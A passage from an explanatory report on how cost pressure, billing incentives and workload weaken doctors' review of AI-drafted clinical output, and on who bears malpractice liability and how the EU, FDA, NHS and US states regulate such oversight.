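Random checks of low-scoring mammograms would add little. Suppose one in 1,000 contains a cancer that a second radiologist would find. A programme that gave 2,000 of them a second reading would expect to find two cancers, too few to tell whether the software was getting worse. The programme could learn more by looking up the scores the software had given to women who were later diagnosed with cancer. If many had scored low, the programme would know that the score required for a second reading was too high, or that the software was missing a particular kind of tumour.

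Hospitals can also set rules that the software can't override. For example, they could require a radiologist to read a patient's X-ray the same day if the patient has coughed up blood, whatever the AI's result. Such rules are crude, and people can get them wrong, as Utah's original drug list suggests. But this one would have protected Anna even if the software had flagged nothing on her X-ray, provided that somebody had read her whole message and recorded the blood.

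## Does cost pressure turn the doctor into a control point?

A hospital can weaken review without deciding to, by giving each doctor more to check in the same time. If this goes far enough, the doctor becomes a control point, someone who mainly approves or stops work done by AI or other staff. Cost is the main reason to expect this. Hospitals have to pay for AI tools, and a tool that saves a doctor's time doesn't save the hospital money until someone uses that time.

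### Three uses for a saved hour

If a drafting tool saves Anna's doctor an hour a day, the clinic can let the doctor keep the hour or fill it with more patients. A doctor who keeps it might check drafts more carefully or go home on time. If eight doctors each save an hour of an eight-hour day, the clinic can instead leave the next vacancy unfilled and share out the work.

The companies that sell record systems leave employers to decide how to use the time saved. Seth Howard, an executive at Epic, said in Healthcare Dive's *Could artificial intelligence increase clinician burden?* that productivity gains often leave doctors with more visits, and that hospitals and doctors need to discuss how to use the time. Rachel Wilkes of Meditech, a rival vendor, said that some organisations want to schedule more patients and that the decision is theirs.

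If the clinic adds patients or cuts staff, each doctor has more drafts to review. The example below assumes that a doctor has an hour a day for drafts and that 2% of drafts contain a serious error. The doctor misses two-thirds of the errors at the lower volume, as in Biro's experiment, and an assumed 80% when rushed.

| | 60 drafts a day | 120 drafts a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time per draft | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
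| Drafts with a serious error | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Share of errors missed | Two-thirds | 80% |
| Errors that reach patients | 0.8 | 1.9 |

More than twice as many errors reach patients, mostly because there are more drafts. Two doctors with 60 drafts each would together let through 1.6 errors a day. The rushed doctor lets through about 0.3 more, or one extra error every three days. The clinic would have to weigh that extra harm against a second doctor's salary.

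A better tool could cancel out the effect of rushing. If the share of drafts with serious errors fell from 2% to below about 1.7%, the rushed doctor would let through no more errors per draft than the unhurried doctor did before. So higher volume doesn't have to make each patient less safe. But a hospital that relies on this needs to know how many errors its doctors miss when they hurry, and the 80% here is only a guess.

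### Half an extra visit a week

The best evidence on what happens to saved time comes from studies of ambient scribes. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,809 clinicians who had a scribe with 6,772 who didn't, at five US academic centres. For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, clinicians with a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation and 13 fewer minutes in the record overall.

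Summaries of this study sometimes omit the unit of time for the 16-minute saving. It can't be per visit, because clinicians in *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* spent a median of only seven to nine minutes on notes per appointment. *Administrative AI* (2026), a report from the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which evaluates digital health tools, gives a much lower estimate of about two hours per physician per year. At the rate Rotenstein and colleagues found, a doctor would save two hours of documentation in about eight full clinic days.

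Clinicians with a scribe also did about half a visit more per week than the comparison group, after statistical adjustment. The actual number of visits fell in both groups, by about 1.5 a week for clinicians with a scribe and 1.8 for those without. None of the five centres required clinicians to book extra patients in return for a scribe.

Clinicians who adopted a scribe had been doing about 28 visits a week. If each visit took half an hour, that would be 14 hours of patient time, and the scribe would save about 23 minutes of work in the record. The extra half a visit a week would take up 15 of those minutes. This rough calculation suggests that more than half of the saved time went to patients, even though no employer demanded it.

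Clinicians didn't clearly spend less time on the record outside working hours. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have used some of the saved time to check documentation for accuracy or answer messages, but the study didn't measure this. It also wasn't randomised, and at four of the five centres clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, so those who expected to benefit most may have been the first to sign up.

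### When pay depends on output

An employer can get doctors to see more patients by paying them to do so, without ordering it. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) studied a network of six US hospitals that gave some doctors an AI scribe called Abridge earlier than others. It measured output in work relative value units, which US health systems use to compare the work involved in different services. Doctors typically earn a base salary plus a bonus that depends largely on these units.

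Output per doctor rose by about 20% once doctors became eligible for the scribe. The table compares this result with the five-centre study and with *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026), which covers doctors at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). UCSF was also one of the five centres, so those two studies overlap.

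| | Rotenstein and colleagues | Holmgren and colleagues | Aslim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra visits per clinician | About 2 a month | About 3.5 a month | 5–6 a month |
| Extra billing per clinician | $167 a month | About $254 a month | About 20% more work units |

UCSF had no productivity requirement for doctors with a scribe either. The larger rise in the Abridge network might reflect its bonuses, its doctors' working patterns or how it introduced the scribe, and these studies can't separate those explanations.

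Aslim and colleagues also found that doctors left 80–90% of the AI's text unchanged and accepted a larger share as they gained experience. Doctors who are turning into control points would behave this way, seeing more patients and changing less of what the AI writes. But Aslim and colleagues think that doctors learn to structure their conversations so that the scribe writes better notes, which would also mean fewer edits. If experienced users caught as many planted errors as new users did, their lighter editing would not be a concern.

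### More money from the same visit

Hospitals can also recover the cost of a scribe by billing more for each visit. US insurers pay for office visits at five levels, and the record has to justify the level billed. In Advisory Board's *AI scribes can save providers time, but are the costs worth it?* (2026), Bobby DuPre of FMOL Health, a hospital system, says that burnt-out doctors often document only enough to bill for level 3. A scribe's fuller note may show that the visit qualified for level 4 or 5, and the scribe may suggest extra billing codes.

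Some executives now expect this. Mac Boyter of the research company KLAS described a hospital's chief medical information officer who first called scribes "magic" and now wants "coding uplift" from them. Advisory Board belongs to Optum, whose parent company also owns a large health insurer, so it has some interest in the subject.

*Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) cites figures from the maker of the AI scribe used at Riverside Health, a hospital system in Virginia, that show an 11% rise in doctors' work units. But a Riverside representative said in Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes* that scribes hadn't led to more visits. If both are right, the extra units came mostly from higher billing per visit.

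It is harder to tell whether such bills are inflated or earlier ones were too low. Aslim and colleagues argue that the extra complex visits in their study reflect care that doctors delivered, because the scribe records each visit more fully. That may justify the bills, but some of the 20% gain could then be better recording of work doctors were already doing. Holmgren and colleagues say they can't determine from their data whether the coding was accurate or was upcoding, which means billing for a more complex service than the patient received.

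Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* looked at six health systems that use AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and by 12 to 20 points for new ones. But the analysis had no comparison group, most of the period came before AI scribes were common, and the rules for choosing a billing level changed in 2021. Trilliant Health considers better documentation a more likely explanation than fraud.

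Higher billing could protect doctors from pressure to see more patients, because it gives the hospital another way to pay for the scribe, but that protection may not last. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 Cigna, a large US insurer, began paying many level 4 and 5 claims at one level lower unless the record clearly supports the higher level. Advisory Board puts the average difference at $50 a visit. Holmgren and colleagues estimated that a scribe brings in about $3,044 a year per doctor, so an insurer could cancel that gain by downgrading 61 visits a year for each doctor, little more than one a week. The hospital would then have more reason to look for savings in doctors' time.

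Dai and colleagues propose that hospitals switch off automatic acceptance of AI text, require doctors to actively review diagnoses and billing codes, and compare a random sample of signed notes with the recordings. The network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps recordings for only 30 days, so it would have to make the comparison within that time.

### Targets for using the tool

Some employers also track how much doctors use their scribes. Sutter Health, a Californian hospital system, runs monthly reports, offers help to doctors who aren't using the tool and reassigns the licences of those who still don't, according to the AMA's *With ambient AI, 93% of doctors can give patients “full attention”*. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* reports that one organisation set a minimum of 48% use to help decide who received a licence.

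A target for how often doctors use the drafting tool is milder than a target for how many patients they see, and it is reasonable not to pay for unused licences. But a usage target could discourage doctors from writing the note themselves when a case is complicated, which may be when writing helps them think. A hospital could avoid this by excluding complicated visits from the target.

The financial pressure also varies. In a KFF Health News story carried by Good Morning America, Robert Wachter called scribes "part of keeping doctors happy" and said many health systems are relaxing their demand for a strict financial return. A hospital that struggles to recruit may gain more by keeping a doctor than by adding visits to that doctor's week.

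### Clinics where an assistant sees the patient

Akido, a US healthcare company, uses software called ScopeAI that, unlike a scribe, takes the doctor out of the room with the patient. HIT Consultant (2025) describes a visit in which a medical assistant meets the patient and the software prompts the assistant with questions based on the patient's answers. ScopeAI then writes a report with a preliminary diagnosis, a proposed treatment plan and the reasons for each decision. One doctor or other qualified clinician oversees a team of assistants, and reviews and edits the plan before any orders go through.

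The doctor's role described in Web Summit's *Solving humanity’s healthcare crisis means turning to AI* is close to the definition of a control point. The piece reports that visits last 45 minutes and that each doctor can handle four times as many patients a day. Suppose a doctor used to see 16 patients in eight hours. With 64, the doctor would have seven and a half minutes for each, including any time spent talking to the patient. The visits would take 48 hours in total, which is a full day's work for six assistants.

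An average of seven and a half minutes per patient is much longer than most doctors spend on a drafted reply, and may be enough to review a simple case properly. But the doctor would mostly be judging the patient from a report, and would find omissions as hard to spot as a doctor reading a summary does. A doctor who spends half an hour on each of eight difficult patients would also have only about four minutes for each of the other 56.

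Anna might do well at such a clinic. In 45 minutes, an assistant with good prompts would probably hear about the blood, which her own clinic could have missed in a message. But the assistant might not learn that she looks after her husband, and a doctor who read a sensible plan for surgery would have no reason to ask.

Akido has grown quickly. Pennic (2026) reports in *Akido Unveils First AI-Native Health System Powered by ScopeAI* that it operates 100 clinics, offers virtual and mobile care, and serves a million patients. The company also says that 53% of patients got care the same day, and that emergency department visits fell by 55% among homeless people its teams treat in Los Angeles. This fall is hard to interpret without a comparison group, because people often join such programmes when they are sickest and would have needed fewer emergency visits later anyway. To judge the doctor's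 role, it would help to know how many plans each doctor approves in an hour, how often they change one, and how many planted errors they catch.

### A signature every 1.2 seconds

Doctors at the health insurer Cigna rejected claims with almost no review, the news organisation ProPublica reported in March 2023. A Cigna system compared patients' diagnoses with the tests and procedures the company would cover for those diagnoses, and passed claims that didn't match to a company doctor to reject. Doctors could sign off these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

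At that speed, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 5,000 hours at one minute each. Cigna replied that the system was simple sorting software, not AI, and that it reviewed claims only after patients had received their care. Those are fair distinctions, but a patient could still get the bill, and nobody could tell from the doctor's signature how little review there had been.

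An insurer also has different financial incentives from a hospital. It saves money when its doctor wrongly upholds a denial, whereas a hospital usually gains nothing from an error in a patient's letter. The bulk denials therefore show how fast sign-off can become when nobody with power over the process benefits from slowing it down, but they don't show that hospitals will go as far.

States have responded by requiring more of the reviewer. A California law in force since January 2025 bars insurers from letting AI alone deny care as medically unnecessary. A doctor or another qualified professional must decide, taking into account the patient's history and circumstances. A 2025 Arizona law requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent judgment. These laws prohibit signing denials in batches without reading them, but neither sets a minimum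 time per case or a maximum number of cases per doctor, so an insurer could formally comply while still giving its doctors too little time.

Insurers now use AI to sort requests for prior authorisation, the approval a doctor must get before giving certain treatments. PHTI reports that more than 50 insurers promised in June 2025 to require prior authorisation for fewer services and to answer at least 80% of complete electronic requests in real time by 2027. Fast automatic approval is much less worrying than fast denial, because a patient whose treatment the software approves has nothing to appeal.

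According to PHTI, patients or their doctors appeal 12% of denials in Medicare Advantage, the private insurance version of the US programme for older people, and 82% of those appeals succeed. People probably appeal the weakest denials, so this doesn't mean 82% of all denials are wrong.

AI can also create more work for reviewers at both doctors' offices and insurers. The offices use it to write requests and appeals, and the insurers use it to question those submissions. One healthcare provider at a PHTI workshop said that "bots don't get tired of asking questions, so my review queue keeps growing".

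Cost can influence what a reviewer decides as well as how quickly. In *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven German hospital doctors who had used an AI tool for choosing antibiotics. Some worried that savings from AI would put pressure on doctors, and one imagined insurers urging doctors to follow the AI's advice. Even a doctor with plenty of time could find it hard to reject a recommendation if it was the cheaper option.

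### The case for seeing more patients

More patients per doctor can be good. The Association of American Medical Colleges projects that the US could be short of up to 86,000 doctors by 2036, according to MedTech Spectrum's *Akido Builds AI-Native Health System Across 100 US Clinics*. If a clinic fills a saved hour with three people who would otherwise have waited six weeks, it may well prevent more harm than the slightly hastier checks cause. If the clinic in the earlier example can't find a second doctor, 60 patients a day will go without a reply unless the first doctor rushes.

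Patients may also get more attention during the visit. The AMA reports on a survey of patients whose doctors used scribes. Of these patients, 47% said the doctor spent less time looking at the computer, 39% said the doctor spent more time speaking to them directly, and 56% said the scribe had improved the visit.

AI scribes may ease doctors' burnout even if doctors don't keep the time saved. Rebecca Mishuris, the five-centre study's senior author, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the time saved was unlikely to fully explain the fall in burnout that other studies have found. Seeing one extra patient a week therefore wouldn't necessarily undo the benefit, though seeing several extra patients a day might.

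Lower cost is a weaker argument so far. PHTI concludes that AI in billing is raising medical spending. In a PwC survey reported by Digital Health Insights, nearly 70% of the actuaries ranked AI documentation and coding tools among their top three cost drivers. A hospital can therefore save money on each visit while patients and employers pay more for it. However, Axios reports that good data for 2025, when scribes spread widely, were still missing in April 2026.

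### Finding out where the time goes

The scribe studies followed clinicians who were already in their jobs, so they can't show whether hospitals hired fewer doctors because of the scribes. In breast screening, a tool that cuts radiologists' readings by 44% could help a programme clear its backlog or manage with fewer radiologists, and the trial couldn't show which a programme would choose.

Hospitals already hold most of the data needed to answer this question. They could publish the number of patients and drafts per doctor before and after they introduce a tool, the time doctors spend on each draft, and the number of posts they leave unfilled. If patients per doctor rose while time per draft fell, the saved time would be going to more patients instead of to checking. If both rose, doctors would be seeing more patients and also spending more time checking.

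A trial could also test how the choice affects safety. A hospital could give every doctor the same scribe, then randomly assign half to keep the saved time and half to take extra patients. Researchers could plant errors to see whether the busier doctors missed more, and survey the doctors to see whether the busier ones still felt less exhausted. The trial would replace the guessed 80% in the example with a measured figure.

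### Limits on how much one person may check

US law already limits how many cases one person may check in cervical screening. In 1987, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that overworked laboratory staff were missing cancers on smear tests, and Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments the following year. Under the federal rules that followed, a person may screen at most 100 slides in 24 hours and must take at least eight hours to screen that many, which allows almost five minutes a slide.

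The rules also require each laboratory to set a personal limit for every screener, based partly on a recheck of 10% of the slides that person called negative. The laboratory must reassess this limit at least every six months and may not treat the maximum of 100 as a performance target.

Regulators have adapted the limit to software. If a screener looks only at the areas of a slide that an imaging system has selected, the slide counts as half, so the daily maximum rises to 200. If the screener then examines the whole slide as well, it counts as one and a half, so a screener who doubts the software's selection gets credit for the extra checking.

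California caps the number of patients per hospital nurse, with no more than two in intensive care, and some US states cap how many physician assistants one doctor may supervise. A state could similarly cap how many AI-guided visits one doctor may oversee.

A fixed limit would suit drafted replies less well than slides, because one reply may need ten seconds and another ten minutes. A hospital could instead reserve a minute of working time for every draft it sends a doctor. Sixty drafts would then take an hour of the schedule, so the hospital couldn't double the volume without giving up appointments. It could also send fewer drafts to doctors who catch too few planted errors. Either rule would reduce the saving that led the hospital to buy the tool, so few hospitals are likely to adopt one unless their competitors have to do the same.

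## Who answers for harm when review fails?

When a rushed doctor approves a faulty draft, the record shows the doctor's signature but not how many other drafts were waiting. If the draft harms a patient, a court may have to decide who pays compensation, and a medical board may decide whether to discipline the doctor. Safety regulators mostly act earlier, by setting conditions for selling or using the tool.

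### A swollen calf

Suppose Anna has an operation for lung cancer. Ten days later she writes to her clinic that her left calf is swollen and sore, and asks whether she can take more painkillers. Swelling in one leg soon after surgery can mean a blood clot, which can travel to the lungs. The drafting tool produces a friendly reply about painkillers and resting the leg, with no advice to get urgent care. Her doctor approves it in 20 seconds. Two days later a clot reaches her lungs. She survives, but stays short of breath and can no longer look after her husband alone.

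In both the US and Germany, a patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026).

The duty of care is easy to prove, because Anna is the doctor's patient. The doctor breached it if a reasonably careful doctor would not have sent that reply. The AI's involvement makes little difference, because the doctor approved the text and sent it as their own. Causation may be harder to prove, because Anna has to show that a warning would more likely than not have prevented her injury. If prompt treatment prevents lasting damage in 70 of 100 such patients, she will probably succeed. If it prevents it in only 40, she would lose in many courts, although some US states allow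 a claim for the lost chance of recovery.

The doctor might point to Joshua Biro's experiment, in which most doctors missed the error in each faulty draft, including one about a possible clot. That is a weak defence, because the legal standard is what a careful doctor would do, which may be more than most doctors do when they skim. The result could be more damaging to the hospital and the tool's maker, since it suggests both could have foreseen that review would miss errors like this one.

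Anna could sue the hospital on two grounds. If it employs the doctor, it generally has to pay for the doctor's negligence, and she doesn't have to prove that managers did anything wrong. She could also argue that the hospital itself was negligent, for example because it gave the doctor 20 minutes to review 60 drafts or ignored earlier reports of missing warnings. For that claim, she would need the hospital's internal records and an expert to say what a careful hospital would have done.

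A patient suing the maker would probably argue that the tool was defectively designed or came with inadequate warnings. US courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. The maker would also say that it told the hospital to have a clinician review every draft.

| Claim against | What Anna would have to prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor | A careful doctor would have warned her, and the warning would have prevented the injury | Showing that earlier treatment would have worked |
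| The hospital, as employer | The doctor was negligent and worked for the hospital | Many US doctors are independent contractors |
| The hospital, for its own negligence | A careful hospital would have tested the tool or allowed more time, and she would then have got the warning | Few agreed standards, and the hospital holds the evidence |
| The maker | The tool was defective, and the defect caused the injury | The maker blames the doctor's review |

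Anna's claim against the maker would be easier under the EU's new product liability directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. She wouldn't have to prove that the maker was careless. If technical complexity made a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court could presume one if she showed that a defect was likely. A doctor's failure to catch the fault wouldn't reduce what the maker owed her. But the maker could still argue that a draft meant for a doctor to check isn't defective just because it is sometimes incomplete.

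### What the medical boards expect

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the state bodies that license and discipline US doctors. Its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) says the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should be accountable for any harm. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a health lawyer, links this to the view behind a 2016 federal law that the doctor still makes the decision when software only supports it. According to his firm Epstein Becker Green's page, *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus*, the doctor remains responsible even if the hospital supplied the AI.

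Under the policy, a doctor who follows an AI's recommendation should be ready to explain why. Following it without a reason may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. A doctor who departs from the recommendation should document the reason. If Anna's doctor spent 15 seconds writing a one-line justification for each of 60 drafts, that would take 15 of the 20 minutes the clinic had set aside for reviewing them.

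FSMB accepts that some algorithms are too complex for a doctor to explain step by step, but still expects "a reasonable interpretation" of how the AI reached its output. Ashoo points out that a language model's explanation is itself generated text and may not accurately describe how the model produced its answer. A doctor who repeats it could be giving a plausible but inaccurate account. Explaining the decision from the facts about the patient would be safer.

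The boards focus on doctors partly because they can discipline a doctor but have no authority over a software company. The policy says hospitals should give doctors training and performance reports for each tool, and should regularly review how well the tools work, but a board can't punish a hospital that fails to do so. The policy also doesn't determine how a court would divide compensation between the doctor, the hospital and the tool's maker.

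The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) may revise its 2024 AI policy. In May 2026 it set up a working group to assess the policy and draft recommendations or model guidelines (FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026)). No revised policy had appeared by early December. The group will focus on tools that work with little or no direct supervision by a doctor. The 2024 rule fits those tools badly, because there may be no doctor who used the AI. In July, 11 organisations urged FSMB to get state boards to oppose AI prescription renewals until their legality and safety had been reviewed (Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026)).

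### Radiologists who disagreed with the AI

Few malpractice cases about clinical AI have reached a verdict, so researchers ask members of the public to judge hypothetical ones. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 participants read about a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or an abnormality in another patient's chest. One version didn't mention AI, and four others gave different information about an AI's findings and accuracy. The results suggest that a radiologist could fare worse in court after missing something an AI had found than after missing it without any AI.

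*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, a later study by the same team, tested whether the radiologist's way of working mattered. The 282 mock jurors read about a case in which an AI correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. Some jurors read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the flag. Others read that the radiologist had looked first without the AI and then again with it.

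| | Jurors who thought the radiologist had failed in their duty |
|---|---|
| One reading, after the AI's flag | 106 of 142 (74.7%) |
| Two readings, before and after the flag | 74 of 140 (52.9%) |

Jurors blamed the radiologist more often after one reading than after two. The difference is 22 percentage points, and the true figure is probably between 11 and 33. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a relative increase of almost 50%, but these counts give 41%. Even with two readings, just over half of the jurors blamed the radiologist.

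A second reading might therefore protect the doctor somewhat, but it may do less for the patient. In the heart-sound experiment, people who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's were no better at resisting wrong advice. A second reading also takes time. The radiologist in the earlier example spends ten minutes on each scan and is busy 80% of the day. Adding a three-minute second look at every scan would raise that to 104%. Looking again only at the 15% of scans that the software flags would raise it to about 84%, which is manageable. But the first reading is independent only if the radiologist doesn't know about the flag, and a sorting tool reveals the flag by moving the scan to the top of the list.

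In a study by Tacconelli and colleagues, each participant read one of four versions of a story about a treatment decision. An AI recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer, her doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and she came to harm. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

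| | US adults (1,202) | German adults (1,358) | German doctors (248) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advised standard dose, doctor accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| AI advised standard dose, doctor rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| AI advised non-standard dose, doctor accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| AI advised non-standard dose, doctor rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, which must be a slip on a seven-point scale.)

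The researchers included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, whereas US juries choose between experts hired by each side. All three groups gave their lowest rating to a doctor who rejected standard advice. When the advice was non-standard, accepting or rejecting it made little difference to the rating. In 2019, Nicholson Price and two colleagues raised the worry that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following AI advice that departs from standard care, and these results are some evidence against it.

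Every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so these participants were fairly lenient towards a doctor whose patient had come to harm. But they judged only one story, and the analysis excluded nearly half of the US adults who took part because they didn't finish or failed attention checks. In all these experiments, participants judged alone from a short text, without lawyers or other jurors to persuade them.

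None of the stories was about a drafted reply. The radiologist and the cancer doctor knew what the AI had recommended and made a choice, whereas Anna's doctor didn't choose to leave out the warning. Jurors might be more forgiving because the draft was misleading, or less forgiving because the doctor barely read Anna's message.

### Why agreeing can feel safer

A doctor can get into trouble by accepting a wrong flag or by overriding a correct one. Accepting a wrong flag may lead the doctor to order a harmful test without a good reason, which breaches the medical boards' policy. If the doctor overrides a correct flag, the record will show that the tool flagged the problem and the doctor dismissed it.

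Wrongly disagreeing with an AI seems to be riskier for a doctor than wrongly agreeing with it. In an earlier experiment by the radiology team, mock jurors were less likely to blame a radiologist who had agreed with the AI than one who had disagreed. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He added that the doctor's caution then leads to anxiety and extra tests for patients. The endocrinologist with the flagged thyroid cyst faced the same pressure.

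Hindsight adds to the blame for overriding the software. In the first example of 1,000 scans, 84 of the software's 148 flags were wrong, so a good radiologist would have to override many of them, but a jury hears only about the one override that ended in injury. The radiology team also found that telling jurors the AI's error rate reduced the blame. A hospital that measures how often its tool raises false alarms could therefore help its doctors in court as well as in the clinic. The figures would help less if they showed that the tool's flags were nearly always right.

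### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides the duty of oversight between the maker and the hospital. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as quoted in *The EU AI Act*. Hospitals must also monitor the system and keep its logs. Fines for breaching the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

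These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union amended the Act in July because standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The later date applies to AI in medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that the negotiations kept these devices under the high-risk rules, settling a long-running question. But Annex III lists emergency patient triage systems, so some triage tools could face the earlier date.

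Hospitals may need the extra time. *The EU AI Act* cites a study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready. But the amendment also confirms a wide exception for existing products. A maker that has sold even one unit of a system before the deadline can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A scan reader launched in July 2028 could therefore be exempt for years.

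Article 14 of the Act also gives no detailed guidance on what effective oversight looks like in practice, as Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025) note in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*. A hospital could train its doctors well and give them the authority to reject any draft, yet leave them only 20 seconds to review each one. Anna's lawyer could argue that this isn't "necessary support", but no court has yet decided how much time that phrase requires. Because the Act is a safety law, a fine under it wouldn't compensate her.

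### What the FDA leaves to the doctor

In the US, decision-support software falls outside the medical device rules if it meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, and it must work from ordinary medical information. It must also support a health professional's decision without replacing their judgment, and let them independently review the basis for its recommendation so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

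To meet the last condition, the agency recommends that the maker describe the algorithm, the data behind it and its test results in plain language. The output should also flag missing or unusual patient information. The guidance isn't binding, and makers can satisfy the law in other ways.

| Tool | Likely position under the FDA's guidance |
|---|---|
| Software that looks for a tumour on Anna's X-ray | A medical device, because it analyses an image |
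| An alert that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours | A medical device, because the decision is urgent |
| An estimate of long-term heart risk from smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules if a doctor can review the basis |
| A tool that gathers follow-up instructions for discharge papers | Can fall outside the rules if a doctor can review the basis |

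Urgent decisions fail the last condition because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA also notes that automation bias increases when people have to act fast. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

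The FDA's reasoning about urgency would also apply to a doctor with a long queue. A doctor with 20 seconds to answer a request about painkillers has no more chance to review the basis for the software's recommendation than one in an emergency, even though the request may not look urgent. Under the guidance, the FDA considers what the maker intended the software to do and whether it gives the doctor enough information, but not how the hospital is staffed.

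It is less clear how to classify a tool that drafts replies. A tool that only turns the doctor's decision into polite English is hard to describe as decision support. One that tells Anna what to do about her leg is closer to giving medical advice, and software that advises patients directly meets the definition of a device. But the maker could argue that the tool's user is the doctor, who decides what to send.

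If a tool falls outside the device rules, the FDA doesn't check its accuracy before doctors start using it. Anna's doctor would have to rely on any tests the hospital had run, and her lawyer would have no FDA file showing what the maker knew about missing warnings. In several of its examples of lightly regulated software, the FDA assumes that a professional will review, revise and finalise the output, so the doctor's review is part of the reason nobody else has to check the tool.

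### Britain and the US states

Britain treats some drafting tools more strictly. In its April 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, NHS England says that a scribe that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation is likely to be a medical device, whereas US makers generally sell scribes as documentation software outside the device rules. NHS England expects clinicians to review a scribe's output and correct it if necessary before anyone acts on it. It also warns NHS organisations that they may still be liable for claims over AI products, and that there are few court decisions to guide them.

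An NHS patient may find it easier to get compensation than an American patient would. State-backed schemes cover negligence claims against NHS hospitals and GPs in England, so compensation wouldn't depend on the doctor's own money or insurance. The patient would still have to prove negligence, and the doctor could still face the professional regulator.

Since January 2025, California has required clinics to label AI-generated messages that contain clinical information about a patient, and to explain how to reach a human. But the law exempts messages that a licensed or certified professional has read and reviewed. If Anna's clinic were in California, her doctor's approval could remove a notice that might have prompted her to phone. A careless review would then be worse for her than a labelled reply that nobody had checked.

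A 2025 Texas law requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients and to review the records it creates, following the state medical board's standards. In 2025, Illinois also banned AI from making therapeutic decisions by itself, and it requires a licensed professional to review and approve any therapy treatment plan that AI generates. These laws make it clearer that somebody must review the output, but neither sets a minimum time for doing so.

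### Proposals to share the liability

Giorgetti and colleagues warn that doctors could become a "liability sponge", absorbing blame that belongs partly to others. In their example, a clinic turns its doctors into control points and gives them more patients, but the doctors may be held legally liable for a workflow the clinic designed. Giorgetti and colleagues want each party's liability to reflect its real control over the decision.

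Others would shift more of the cost to whichever organisation can best prevent the harm. The table compares four possible arrangements.

| Proposal | What would change for Anna | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Divide liability by actual control | The court would weigh the doctor's workload and the tool's design | Nobody has agreed how to measure control, so cases could become slow and expensive |
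| Make the hospital liable for all AI-related harm | She could claim from one organisation without proving who erred | Small hospitals would pay for faults they had no means of finding |
| Make the maker liable without proof of carelessness | She would only have to prove a defect and the harm it caused | The maker doesn't control how much time doctors get, and may raise prices or withdraw useful tools |
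| Pay patients from a fund financed by a levy on AI tools | She could get money without suing anyone | A flat levy would charge careful and careless makers the same |

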